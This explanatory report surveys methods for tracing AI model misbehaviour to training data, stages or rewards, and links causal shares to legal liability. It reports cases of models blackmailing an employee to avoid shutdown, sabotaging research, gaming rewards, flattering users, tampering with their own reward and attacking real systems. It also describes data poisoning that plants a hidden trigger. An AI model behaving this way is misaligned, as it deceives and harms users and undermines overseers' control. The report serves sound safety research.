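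We can check this on the model that gives one prediction for the measurements 1, 2 and 6. With squared error, the best prediction is 3. The slope of the loss on the last measurement is 2 × (3 − 6) = −6, and the curvature of the total loss is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. The influence of that measurement on the prediction is −(−6)/6 = 1. Doubling its weight should therefore raise the prediction to 4, and removing it should lower the prediction to 2, but the true values are 3.75 and 1.5. The estimate is exact only for tiny changes, because the slope and curvature change with the weight.

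### What the scores hold fixed

The objective determines the loss, and therefore both ∇ℓ(z) and H. The architecture determines what the parameters are and how the outputs depend on them, which affects all three terms. The other examples matter too, because they contribute to H and to the position of the minimum. The same measurement therefore gets a different score in a different setup:

| Setup | Prediction | Predicted drop without the 6 | Actual drop |
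|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Squared error plus a penalty of 3θ² | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Squared error, model cannot exceed 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, slightly lowering the weight of the 6 leaves the best available prediction at 2.5, so the 6 has zero influence. But removing it completely would lower the prediction to 1.5.

Case 2 shows what this means for blame. With O, D and A again equal to 1 for the harmful versions and 0 for the reference versions, the harmful-answer rate in percentage points is

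10D + 10OD + 20ODA.

Data attribution keeps O and A at 1, which leaves 40D, so the contaminated examples account for all 40 points. With the reference objective, the same examples would account for only 10. A data-attribution score measures how much an example matters given this objective and this model. It can't show that the data are more to blame than the objective, because the method never varies the objective. Data Shapley assigns all the credit to the data for the same reason.

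We could use the same derivation to score the objective. If the loss includes a penalty λR(θ), the effect of slightly raising λ is −∇φᵀH⁻¹∇R. In the second row of the table, where λ is 3, the effect is −0.25. But this is a change per unit of λ, while the measured 0.75 is a change per unit of example weight. The mathematics doesn't determine how much penalty is equivalent to one example, so we can't turn the two numbers into shares of responsibility.

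### Datamodels, TRAK and accuracy

For a model with billions of parameters, H would have billions of rows and columns, so researchers approximate it, often with a method called EK-FAC, or leave it out and compare gradients.

Datamodels, which date from 2022, go back to retraining. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, then fit a formula that predicts the behavior from the subset. As Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, explain, a linear datamodel has the form

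θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + …,

where zⱼ is 1 if the subset includes example j and 0 if it doesn't. Each coefficient reflects an example's effect across many subsets, much like the Banzhaf value, rather than its effect on the full dataset alone. TRAK, from 2023, replaces most of the retraining with compressed gradients from a smaller number of models.

The standard accuracy test is the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between the behavior a method predicts and the actual behavior of models retrained on random subsets of the data. EK-FAC scored 0.464 in Vary and colleagues' test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. *MAGIC* (2025) introduced a method that differentiates through the training process and reported near-exact predictions.

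That accuracy doesn't always last over a long training run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested this method on small models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Over stretches of 100 training steps, it scored between 0.86 and 0.99 in a model with 152 million parameters. Over a full run of about 30,500 steps in a smaller model, it scored only 0.17 and 0.22 with two seeds.

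Even accurate rankings applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the new ranking of the same blocks of text had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one. Some types of data ranked more consistently across runs, with worked examples and simple arithmetic facts overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. In a separate test, a model solved none of 200 test problems after all the worked examples were deleted from its training data, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size.

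### Which bad advice matters most

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used influence scores to study emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned the public model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Afterward, about 45% of its answers to a set of general questions were misaligned. To define φ, they had another model grade sampled answers, then combined the gradients so that aligned and misaligned answers counted in opposite directions. They scored every training example, removed some and retrained, using 12 combinations of seed and data order for each test.

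| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| 20% most influential | About 40% |
| 20% least influential | Almost 55% |

The scores clearly contain information, since removing the most influential examples lowered the rate, while removing the same number of the least influential examples raised it, perhaps because these had been diluting stronger examples. A model trained only on the least influential examples still became misaligned. One of the most influential examples told a user to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommended a beginner's Excel class to a business analyst with nine years of experience.

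Filtering by content alone would have missed much of this. When Paulo and colleagues removed the 20% of examples rated most harmful by WildGuard, a harmful-text classifier, the misalignment rate did not change significantly.

Training on a random 5% of the examples caused slightly more misalignment than training on all of them, so the examples that remain after a removal can make up for the missing ones. The drop from 45% to 40% therefore doesn't mean that the most influential fifth of the data produced only a ninth of the misalignment. A random fifth of the dataset was a but-for cause of almost none of the misalignment, although training on it alone could have produced nearly all of it.

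### Why disagreement between models is evidence of interaction

Paulo and colleagues also scored the same examples with models from the Qwen and Llama families. On a dataset of bad automotive advice, the rankings from most pairs of models correlated at 0.3 to 0.6. On career and educational advice, some correlations were negative. Rankings from different seeds of one model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85.

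How much misalignment a training example adds depends on the model, so the data and the model interact. If each example added a fixed amount to any model, every model would rank the examples in the same order, apart from noise. The order would stay the same even if one model doubled the effect of every example. The comparison between seeds shows roughly how much noise to expect, and the rankings from different models disagreed by much more than that. If one example matters more than another in OLMo but less in Llama, neither model's ranking is a property of the data alone.

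These correlations compare estimates that left out H, so the method may have caused some of the disagreement. Retraining provides firmer evidence. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data using other models' scores, the gap between removing the most and least influential examples was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores, but it did not disappear, so the models' scores partly agreed. As with GPT-4o and Qwen, comparing these models doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

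Training from scratch seems to make rankings less stable than fine-tuning does, judging by the correlations of at most 0.09 that Lee and colleagues found between runs. One likely reason is that fine-tuning runs all start from the same trained parameters.

### Choosing the behavior to trace

A score also depends on φ, the measure of behavior. Researchers often use the model's loss on a single answer, but this can pick out training examples that merely share the answer's wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the strength of an internal activity pattern associated with a trait such as "evil". In one test, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions linked the answer to training text about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence linked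 it to text about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues then filtered four datasets, each half harmful and half harmless, and retrained. Concept Influence was the most effective at raising or lowering the "evil" trait. On three of the datasets, its scores correlated only weakly to moderately (0.37 to 0.45) with those of ordinary influence functions. Changing only the definition of the behavior therefore changed which examples seemed responsible for it.

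Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, asked whether insecure code pushes a model's parameters in the same direction as the broadly harmful answers that appear after training on it. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure examples with those of harmful answers. The table shows how often a random insecure example was more similar to the harmful answers than a random secure one, where 50% is chance:

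| Model that supplies the gradients | Before training on insecure code | After | After, with the other model's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 43.1% | 86.5% | 83.2% |
| Qwen | 55.2% | 60.4% | 24.7% |

The training examples are the same throughout, but the link between insecure code and harmful answers is weak or absent before fine-tuning and much stronger in one model than in the other. With Qwen's gradients and Mistral's answers, the secure code usually looked more responsible than the insecure code.

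Some signals do carry over between models. In another experiment, Reddy and colleagues used the gradients of a very small Qwen model to remove 20% of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples. They removed the examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. Attacks that add strings of text to harmful requests then succeeded 37% of the time against a larger Qwen model fine-tuned on the remaining data, compared with 47.7% without filtering. The filtered data also made Llama and Olmo models harder to attack. But removing 40% of the data raised the success rate against Llama from 30% to 39%, about the same as with no filtering. So the effect of removing an example also depends on which others have been removed.

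### Harmful personas and web documents

Training data that resemble a behavior do not necessarily cause it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of internal features that represent harmful personas. They first confirmed that these features can cause misalignment. When they artificially strengthened one feature in Gemma 3 27B, 62% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice.

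Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most strongly. The results included fan pages about fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic political blogs. If these documents were enough to bring out the personas, fine-tuning on them should have caused misalignment. They paired each document with a suitable question, cleaned up its formatting and trained on 1,000 of the pairs. In the run with the most misalignment, 4.6% of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned and 32% were incoherent.

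Next, they had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. This raised misalignment to 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. Pairs generated from random documents produced only 4.0%. So both the subject matter and the way the answers were written contributed, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the instruction-and-response structure from that of the style of machine-written text.

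Despite this result, the original documents could still be partly responsible. The model could have needed them to learn the persona during its original training, even if they are not sufficient to bring it out later. Testing that would require removing such documents and repeating the original training, which Vetter and colleagues could not afford. They also don't know whether the models were trained on these particular documents, because the developers have not published the training data.

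### When clean data strengthen poisoned data

Scores for single examples can miss effects that need several kinds of data together. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. They trained a fresh copy of the model on these "poisoned" lists, with or without clean lists that the original model had written for other users:

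| Training data | German answers when the prompt mentions Michael |
|---|---|
| Poisoned lists only | 0% |
| Clean lists only | 0% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists | 72% |

The same thing happened with misalignment. Clarke and colleagues trained models on 970 examples and tested them with an inoculation prompt from the training data. When every example showed the assistant gaming a grading rule, 6.7% of answers were misaligned. When they replaced four fifths of those examples with clean ones, the rate rose to 15.7%.

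Their explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine two things, the number task and the name Michael, so training could associate German with either. Associating it with the task takes a smaller change to the model, and has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without the German instruction, which leaves the name as the better explanation. A simple ridge regression model gives the strength of the learned trait as

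L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the two kinds are. The penalty acts like invented examples, as in ordinary ridge regression. In effect, a of them show the task without the trait, and c of them show the name without it. With the illustrative values a = 50, c = 1,500 and q = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean ones raises it to 0.76.

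The optimizer also affects what a model learns, but the formula doesn't cover it. When Clarke and colleagues trained a Gemma model with a simpler optimizer, it never learned to answer Michael in German.

Someone who tested the poisoned lists alone would conclude that they were safe. Adding the separate effects of the poisoned and clean lists would predict 0%, but together they produced 72%. The Shapley value would assign 36 percentage points to each kind, so half the responsibility would go to the clean lists. That is defensible as a description of causes, since the clean lists were necessary, but few people would blame whoever supplied them.

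Datamodels can include such combinations. If either of two datasets is enough for an outcome, the formula is z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂, and if both are necessary, it is z₁z₂. A linear datamodel can't represent either formula. Heidari and colleagues developed a compact way to fit formulas with many such products. When they fine-tuned models on facts, a linear datamodel explained 57.9% of the variation in the results, and theirs explained 66.8%. Separate scores were therefore a reasonable first approximation in that experiment. Such a formula could also include variables for the objective and the architecture, as the one for Case 2 does, but fitting it would require retraining with different objectives, networks and data.

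## How do developers trace a behavior to a training stage or reward signal?

Companies train chatbots in stages. They first pretrain the model to predict a huge collection of text, then train it further with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When a finished model misbehaves, its developers usually want to know which stage, dataset or reward to change, rather than which single examples mattered most. A formal method exists for estimating the effect of a stage, but the investigations OpenAI and Anthropic have published rely mostly on comparing outputs and trying remedies.

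### Estimating the effect of a stage

In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) ask how a model would behave if the updates from one stage had never occurred. A stage can be any set of training steps, even a single one. Its effect is the model's actual performance minus that of a model that skipped those steps and took all the others. This but-for comparison uses skipping the stage as the reference version.

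Retraining would answer the question directly. The method instead estimates the answer from records of the original run:

1. Save the gradients and the state of the optimizer at every training step.
2. Pick one step from the stage. Skipping it would have left the parameters where they were, so its immediate effect is the change it made to them.
3. Calculate how much of this change survives each later step. In the simplest form of training, a later step multiplies it by 1 − ηH, where η is the learning rate and H is the curvature of the loss.
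4. Multiply what is left at the end by the slope of the performance measure. This gives the step's effect on behavior.
5. Add up the effects of all the steps in the stage.

Influence functions also use slopes and curvature, but they assume that training has reached the lowest possible loss. This method instead follows the path that training took, so its estimates reflect the optimizer's settings as well as the data. When Zhang and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value partway through a run, the estimated effects of later steps fell.

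### Why the estimates add up and the true effects may not

Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0, and each training stage moves it halfway toward a target in a single step. The target in stage 1 is 4, so the parameter moves to 2. The target in stage 2 is 6, so the parameter moves from 2 to 4.

| Stages skipped | Final value | True effect | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
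| Stage 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 4 | 3 |

The method correctly estimates the effect of skipping either stage alone. Stage 1 moved the parameter by 2 and stage 2 halved that change, so skipping only stage 1 has an effect of 1. If we skip both, stage 1's full change of 2 counts, and the true effect is 4. The method gives 3 because it always estimates a joint effect by adding the separate ones, here 1 and 2.

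The estimates therefore look like shares of a total even when the stages interact. If a harm requires two stages, their true effects overlap, as the but-for reductions do in Case 1. The estimates still add up because the approximation is linear, so this is not evidence that the stages acted separately.

Zhang and colleagues also give an upper limit for the error:

(L D² / 2) × e^(2ηΛ(K − s)).

D is the total size of the stage's updates, and K − s is the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. Λ measures how quickly two slightly different runs drift apart, η is the highest learning rate, and L depends on how much the slopes and curvature vary. Doubling the size of the updates quadruples the limit. If 1,000 more steps multiply the exponential part by 10, 3,000 more steps multiply it by 1,000. So the estimates should be most reliable for short, late stages such as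 fine-tuning, and least reliable for pretraining.

The proof appears to cover a slightly different calculation. In the example above, the curvature is constant and the behavior is the parameter itself, so L is zero and the limit allows no error. But if we treat the two steps as one stage, adding their effects gives 3 instead of 4. The calculation in the proof does not pass the change from an early step through later steps of the same stage, and it gives the correct answer.

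### Comparison with retraining

To test the estimates, Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers in three stages on different data, then retrained them with one stage skipped. The table shows the correlation between the estimated and actual effects:

| Data | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of celebrities (CelebA) | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
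| Chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The X-ray results show that the last stage was not always the easiest to estimate. These correlations compare effects across test examples, so a high value means the method identifies which examples a stage helped or hurt most. But the correlation would be the same if every estimate were half the true size, so it gives little support for saying that one stage mattered twice as much as another.

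The scores can still help developers decide where to look. In the CelebA photographs, blond hair is correlated with gender, so a classifier trained to detect blond hair may learn to use gender instead. Zhang and colleagues divided one training run into ten stages and retrained without the two that had the highest scores for predicting gender. The new classifier relied less on gender. The researchers have not tested the method on models as large as current chatbots and call its use at that scale an open question.

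Even a perfect estimate of a stage's effect would not separate the objective from the data. Each stage has its own examples, loss or reward, and optimizer settings, and skipping the stage removes all of them. If a company's last stage rewards pleasing answers to medical questions, both the reward and the questions contribute to the stage's effect. To separate their contributions, developers would have to repeat the stage with a different reward or different questions.

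Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes discarding part of a training run in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its researchers noticed in February 2026 that a model called Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also piling on disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. The researchers threw away three days of reinforcement learning and resumed from an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model that did not yet have these habits.

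The checkpoint is good evidence that the habits came from those three days. But Anthropic also changed the training environments before resuming. An environment includes both tasks and rewards, so the repair doesn't show which of them caused the habits.

### GPT-4o and changes that were tested separately

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

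According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), developers often test many small changes independently and then combine them into one model. The update it examines included changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic by weakening the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting that behavior.

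An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward scores an honest correction 1 point higher than an agreeable answer, while two new signals each score the agreeable answer 0.6 points higher. If the company adds either signal alone, the correction still leads by 0.4 points. If it adds both, the agreeable answer leads by 0.2 points, and training pushes the model toward agreement. This fits Shapira and colleagues' formula for sycophancy, in which the direction of the change depends on which answers receive more reward.

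OpenAI's account does not establish that an interaction between the changes caused the sycophancy. The company's release process had no tests for sycophancy at the time, so a change that made the model more sycophantic on its own could still have looked beneficial, especially since the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Each change passing its tests is evidence of an interaction only if the tests measured the behavior in question.

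Withdrawing the update restored more balanced answers, so the shift toward sycophancy would not have happened without the update as a whole. The rollback doesn't show how much each change in the update contributed. OpenAI wrote that the thumbs-up reward had "likely" amplified the shift and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory had a broad effect.

### The goblins

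A year later, OpenAI published *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a more detailed investigation of a less harmful habit. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The investigation had several steps, each supporting a different conclusion.

The first clue was that the goblins appeared mostly in responses from "Nerdy", a personality users could choose in ChatGPT. It accounted for only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. The personality's instructions to use playful language could have caused this difference, so it didn't yet show that anything was wrong with the training.

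OpenAI then compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers with either word. The reward didn't necessarily favor the words themselves, because answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the answers again would test this. Either way, training on this reward would have made mentions of goblins more common.

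The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet goblins also appeared without them. OpenAI tracked how often goblins appeared with and without the instructions during training, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy setting to others.

Later fine-tuning could also make goblins more common, because OpenAI uses some of its models' answers as fine-tuning examples. Once the reward had made goblins more common in those answers, more of the examples could contain them. A search of the data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further investigation identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related habits. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes a tool for similar searches, which matches a model's unexpected behavior with patterns in its training data.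 For example, if the prompts in a coding dataset use unusually formal language, a model could learn to treat formal language as a request for code.

GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality option, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI identified the cause, so the reward, the reused answers or both could be responsible. To fix this, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. It did not report results for a model with only one of these changes, so we cannot tell how much each contributed.

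Suppose OpenAI had trained all four combinations, with these invented results:

| Nerdy reward | Fine-tuning data | Goblins per 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Unfiltered | 40 |
| Removed | Unfiltered | 25 |
| Kept | Filtered | 20 |
| Removed | Filtered | 0 |

The Shapley value would attribute 17.5 goblins to the reward and 22.5 to the data. But if the goblins in the data came entirely from earlier models trained with the reward, a company that had never used the reward would have had no goblins in its data either, so all 40 would depend on the reward. An engineer deciding what to change now needs the first division, which covers only the latest training run. To find out how the habit began, someone would need the second, which covers the whole series of models.

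### Three explanations for blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which AI models face fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, a model with access to a company's emails learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude 4 models, along with models from other companies, often threatened to reveal the affair.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic looked for the cause. They began with three hypotheses:

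1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless was accidentally encouraging the behavior.
2. The behavior was a bad generalization from other parts of training, such as those that teach skills.
3. Safety training had gaps, so in these situations Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave.

Anthropic now thinks Claude 4's misbehavior in the test was largely due to a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples in which the model used tools such as email to act on its own. On this account, Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as the stories in its pretraining data would.

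In a related test where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude misbehaved more often when the scenario gave it a different name. This fits the third hypothesis, since safety training had taught the model how Claude behaves, but the model still misbehaved quite often when it was called Claude.

The researchers also had Claude write thousands of dilemmas similar to the tests, then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model did nothing wrong. This lowered the average rate of misbehavior across three tests from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI, and deleted the instructions before training. These responses discussed the model's values and ethical reasons more, and training on the best version lowered the rate to about 3%.

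The difference between 15% and 3% suggests that the explanations in the responses mattered more than the refusals. If Claude had only lacked examples of refusing, the first dataset should have worked much better. A dataset in which Claude advises users about their own ethical dilemmas achieved the same improvement with about 3 million tokens (words or parts of words), while the larger set of artificial dilemmas needed roughly 85 million.

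In another experiment, researchers took a model that had not yet had chat training and trained it on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, the text in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

None of these results rules out the first two hypotheses. To rule them out, Kutasov and colleagues rely on an experiment in which they continued training with reinforcement learning. The improvements lasted, and even a model without the extra documents became better aligned, so this training did not seem to encourage misbehavior. But the experiment used a smaller Claude model and only environments that teach harmlessness, so it is weak evidence against the second hypothesis, which was about other training, such as learning to code.

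Developers can test a suspected cause more directly by removing it or adding more of it. Kutasov and colleagues say that when Anthropic suspects a particular environment, it trains models with and without it. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a test of the second kind, in which Anthropic researchers trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model then carried out unauthorized cyberattacks and tampered with its own reward. Adding a factor can show that it is enough to produce a behavior in a given model, while removing it can show that it was necessary. This experiment supports the view that cheating in training can cause severe misbehavior, but it doesn't show that cheating caused the blackmail.

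### Does a remedy identify the cause?

Adding data may stop the blackmail even if the data were not the problem. *The serotonin theory of depression*, a review of medical research, describes a similar case. Drugs that act on the brain chemical serotonin might relieve depression through an amplified placebo effect or by blunting emotions in general, although people often assume from the drugs' apparent success that a serotonin abnormality helps cause depression. A response to the review, *Is the serotonin hypothesis/theory of depression still relevant?*, points out that the drugs can be effective whether or not the theory is correct, but adds that their success could still support it.

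A successful remedy is stronger evidence about a behavior's cause if it would have failed had the cause been something else. Stories about well-behaved AIs would probably have reduced blackmail even if a faulty reward had been encouraging it, because they push the model in the opposite direction. The drop from 65% to 19% is therefore strong evidence that the stories and documents work, but much weaker evidence about why Claude resorted to blackmail.

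We can learn more from a more specific remedy. Kutasov and colleagues took chats from existing safety training and added descriptions of tools that the model never needed to use, leaving the users' requests unchanged. The model's behavior in the blackmail and sabotage tests improved faster than with the original chats, as we would expect if the lack of tools had been part of the problem. But the researchers also made the system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation, longer and more varied, so either change could have helped.

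The system card for Claude Opus 4, a report released with the model in 2025, describes another case, in which an early version sometimes mentioned Jones Foods, a fictional chicken company. Anthropic traced this to about 150,000 transcripts from one of its own experiments, which had entered the pretraining data without the instructions explaining that the company was fictional. Instead of removing the transcripts and repeating pretraining, Anthropic added examples of an older model responding normally to the same prompts, which mostly stopped the behavior. Someone who knew only the remedy might have blamed the behavior on a lack of such examples rather than on the transcripts.

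### How an omission can be a cause

The third explanation for the blackmail is that something was missing from training. The but-for test applies to omissions as it does to any other factor. Leaving out a dataset was a cause if including it would have prevented the behavior. Under NESS, we can count the absence as one of the actual conditions. What Claude had learned in pretraining, the test scenario and the lack of safety training with tools may together have been sufficient for blackmail, but not if Claude had received that training.

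Too many omissions pass these tests. If a houseplant dies because nobody watered it, the owner's failure to water it was a cause, but so was the failure of every neighbor who could have done so. Similarly, training on the ethical advice, the reasoned refusals or the stories greatly reduced Claude's misbehavior, so the absence of each was a but-for cause of much of it. The absence of any other dataset that would have worked was also a but-for cause. To single out one omission, we need a reason to compare the actual training with training that included that particular dataset.

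Sometimes developers find an obvious reason for a behavior. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 readily obeyed harmful system prompts, and one searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained such prompts. Because the developers had meant to use this dataset, the natural reference version is a model trained with it. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to the company, restoring the dataset had largely solved the problem. The system card more cautiously says that the omission was probably not the only cause and that several different kinds of changes to fine-tuning were needed.

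Developers can also deliberately leave something out of training. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic looked for the origin of biased reasoning in Claude Mythos 5, which had attacked real computer systems during a test while insisting that they were simulated. Anthropic found no single root cause, but it had trained two versions of the model, one with a few environments that taught the model to respect boundaries and one without them. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now considers removing the environments a mistake that likely made the model more misaligned.

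The two versions also differed in their rewards, because the second penalized unnecessary questions, so comparing them does not isolate the omission. A later experiment started from a checkpoint midway through reinforcement learning and added more of these environments. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the results were:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint midway through training | 5.2 |
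| Final Mythos 5 | 4.1 |
| Alternative with more boundary environments | 2.8 |

The 1.3-point difference between the last two models is an estimate of the harm done by this omission. But Anthropic had expanded its collection of such environments by the time of the experiment, which used a broader set than the released model had been trained with. The 1.3 points may therefore overstate the effect of leaving out the few early environments available when the company made its choice.

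In the blackmail case, the developers had not yet made the data that later helped, rather than having lost it or decided against using it. Anthropic's explanation also includes the stories about dangerous AIs in the pretraining data. Gulf News put this part of the explanation in its headline, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The missing data and the stories could both be but-for causes, since better safety training might have overcome the stories, and without the stories Claude might not have needed that training. But Kutasov and colleagues added better stories without removing the existing ones, which shows that stories can influence the behavior, not that science fiction produced it.

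As with CoinRun, it is unclear whether the gap was in the data or the objective. Kutasov and colleagues filled it mostly with examples for Claude to imitate, but they report similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards.

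## Does a causal share settle who should answer for the harm?

We have to connect the objective, the data and the architecture to the people who chose them before we can use a causal share to decide who should answer for a harm.

In Case 2 the Shapley value assigns 21.7 of the 40 points to the data, 11.7 to the objective and 6.7 to the architecture. If one company chose all three factors, it answers for all 40 points however we divide them, so a user harmed by the chatbot gains nothing from learning that the data's share was the largest. The division can still help the company decide what to repair, although the but-for reductions are better for that because they give the effect of each change.

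Now suppose a supplier sold the contaminated dataset, another firm developed the base model with the large network, and a fine-tuning firm set the objective and released the chatbot. The eight harmful-answer rates and the causal shares stay the same, but each share now corresponds to a different firm, so the division may matter for accountability as well as for repairs. It still doesn't settle who should answer for the harm. Wright separates causation from legal responsibility and from who finally pays, and courts use different rules for each.

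### Collecting the whole sum from one firm

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* is an influential summary of American tort law, under which people claim compensation for injuries. Its main standard of factual cause is the but-for test, under which a defendant's conduct is a cause if it was necessary for the harm, even if there were other causes. Factual cause therefore has no degrees. In Case 1, each firm's choice is a cause of the harm, and none is more of a cause than another. Ferey and Dehez note that the Third Restatement criticizes the older "substantial factor" test for assuming that someone could evaluate causal strength.

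If several wrongdoers cause a single harm that no one can reasonably divide, then "each is subject to liability for the entire harm", in the words of a US Supreme Court opinion quoted in *In Re Methyl Tertiary Butyl Ether Litigation*. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full sum from any one of them, and whoever pays can then demand contribution from the others. *Causation and the incentives of multiple injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) mentions a case in which two polluters released different amounts into a lake and killed the owner's fish. The court found the damage indivisible and held the polluters jointly liable.

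Suppose each percentage point of harmful answers causes $1 million of injuries, so total damages are $40 million in both invented cases. If all three firms acted wrongfully in Case 1, the victims could collect the whole $40 million from the fine-tuning firm, even if the data supplier were bankrupt. Under several liability, each firm owes only its own share, so if the firms split the damages equally and the supplier were bankrupt, the victims would get about $26.7 million.

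The rule varies by jurisdiction. In *Piner v. Superior Court*, an Arizona case about a person injured in two collisions, a defendant argued that a state statute had abolished joint and several liability with only two exceptions.

A defendant can avoid paying for all the harm by showing that it is divisible. As Lando and Schweizer read the Restatement, the victim must prove that the defendant's negligence caused some part of the damages. The defendant must then provide evidence for dividing them, or it is treated as having caused all of them. The base-model developer in Case 2 could therefore use the table of eight chatbots to show that half the harm would have occurred with a smaller network. The table would not help in Case 1, because all $40 million depends on the developer's choice.

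The amount a defendant caused also depends on the reference version, which for negligence is careful conduct. In one of Lando and Schweizer's examples, two firms are each allowed to emit 10 units of pollution, but one emits 15 and the other 25. The harm in dollars is the square of total emissions, so it is 40², or $1,600. If the smaller polluter had kept to its limit, the harm would have been 35², or $1,225, so its negligence caused $375 of harm. If the comparison is with emitting nothing, the harm would have been 25², or $625, so the firm caused $975. Courts generally prefer the first comparison, but they may have to use the second if no one can tell what would have happened with careful conduct.

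### Dividing the sum by cause and by fault

*Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) quotes a two-step method from the apportionment part of the Third Restatement. A judge or jury first divides the damages, according to who caused them, into parts that cannot be divided further, and then assigns percentages of responsibility for each part to the people who caused it. These percentages can reflect fault, and the Restatement distinguishes them from the size of the injury each person caused.

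Suppose a jury in Case 2 considers the fine-tuning firm three times as responsible as each of the others, because it released the chatbot without testing it. The weights are 20% for the data supplier, 60% for the fine-tuning firm and 20% for the base-model developer. When only the first two caused a part of the damages, they split it in the ratio of their weights, 1 to 3. In millions of dollars, the result is:

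| Part of the damages | Data supplier | Fine-tuning firm | Base-model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, needs only the data | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, needs the data and the objective | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 20, needs all three factors | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 16.5 | 19.5 | 4 |

This is a weighted Shapley value, which drops the symmetry axiom so that people who made the same causal contribution can pay different amounts. Equal weights would give the ordinary Shapley value, and the data supplier would pay the most, $21.7 million. Ferey and Dehez developed their model for injuries that follow one another, but Case 2 has the same mathematical structure.

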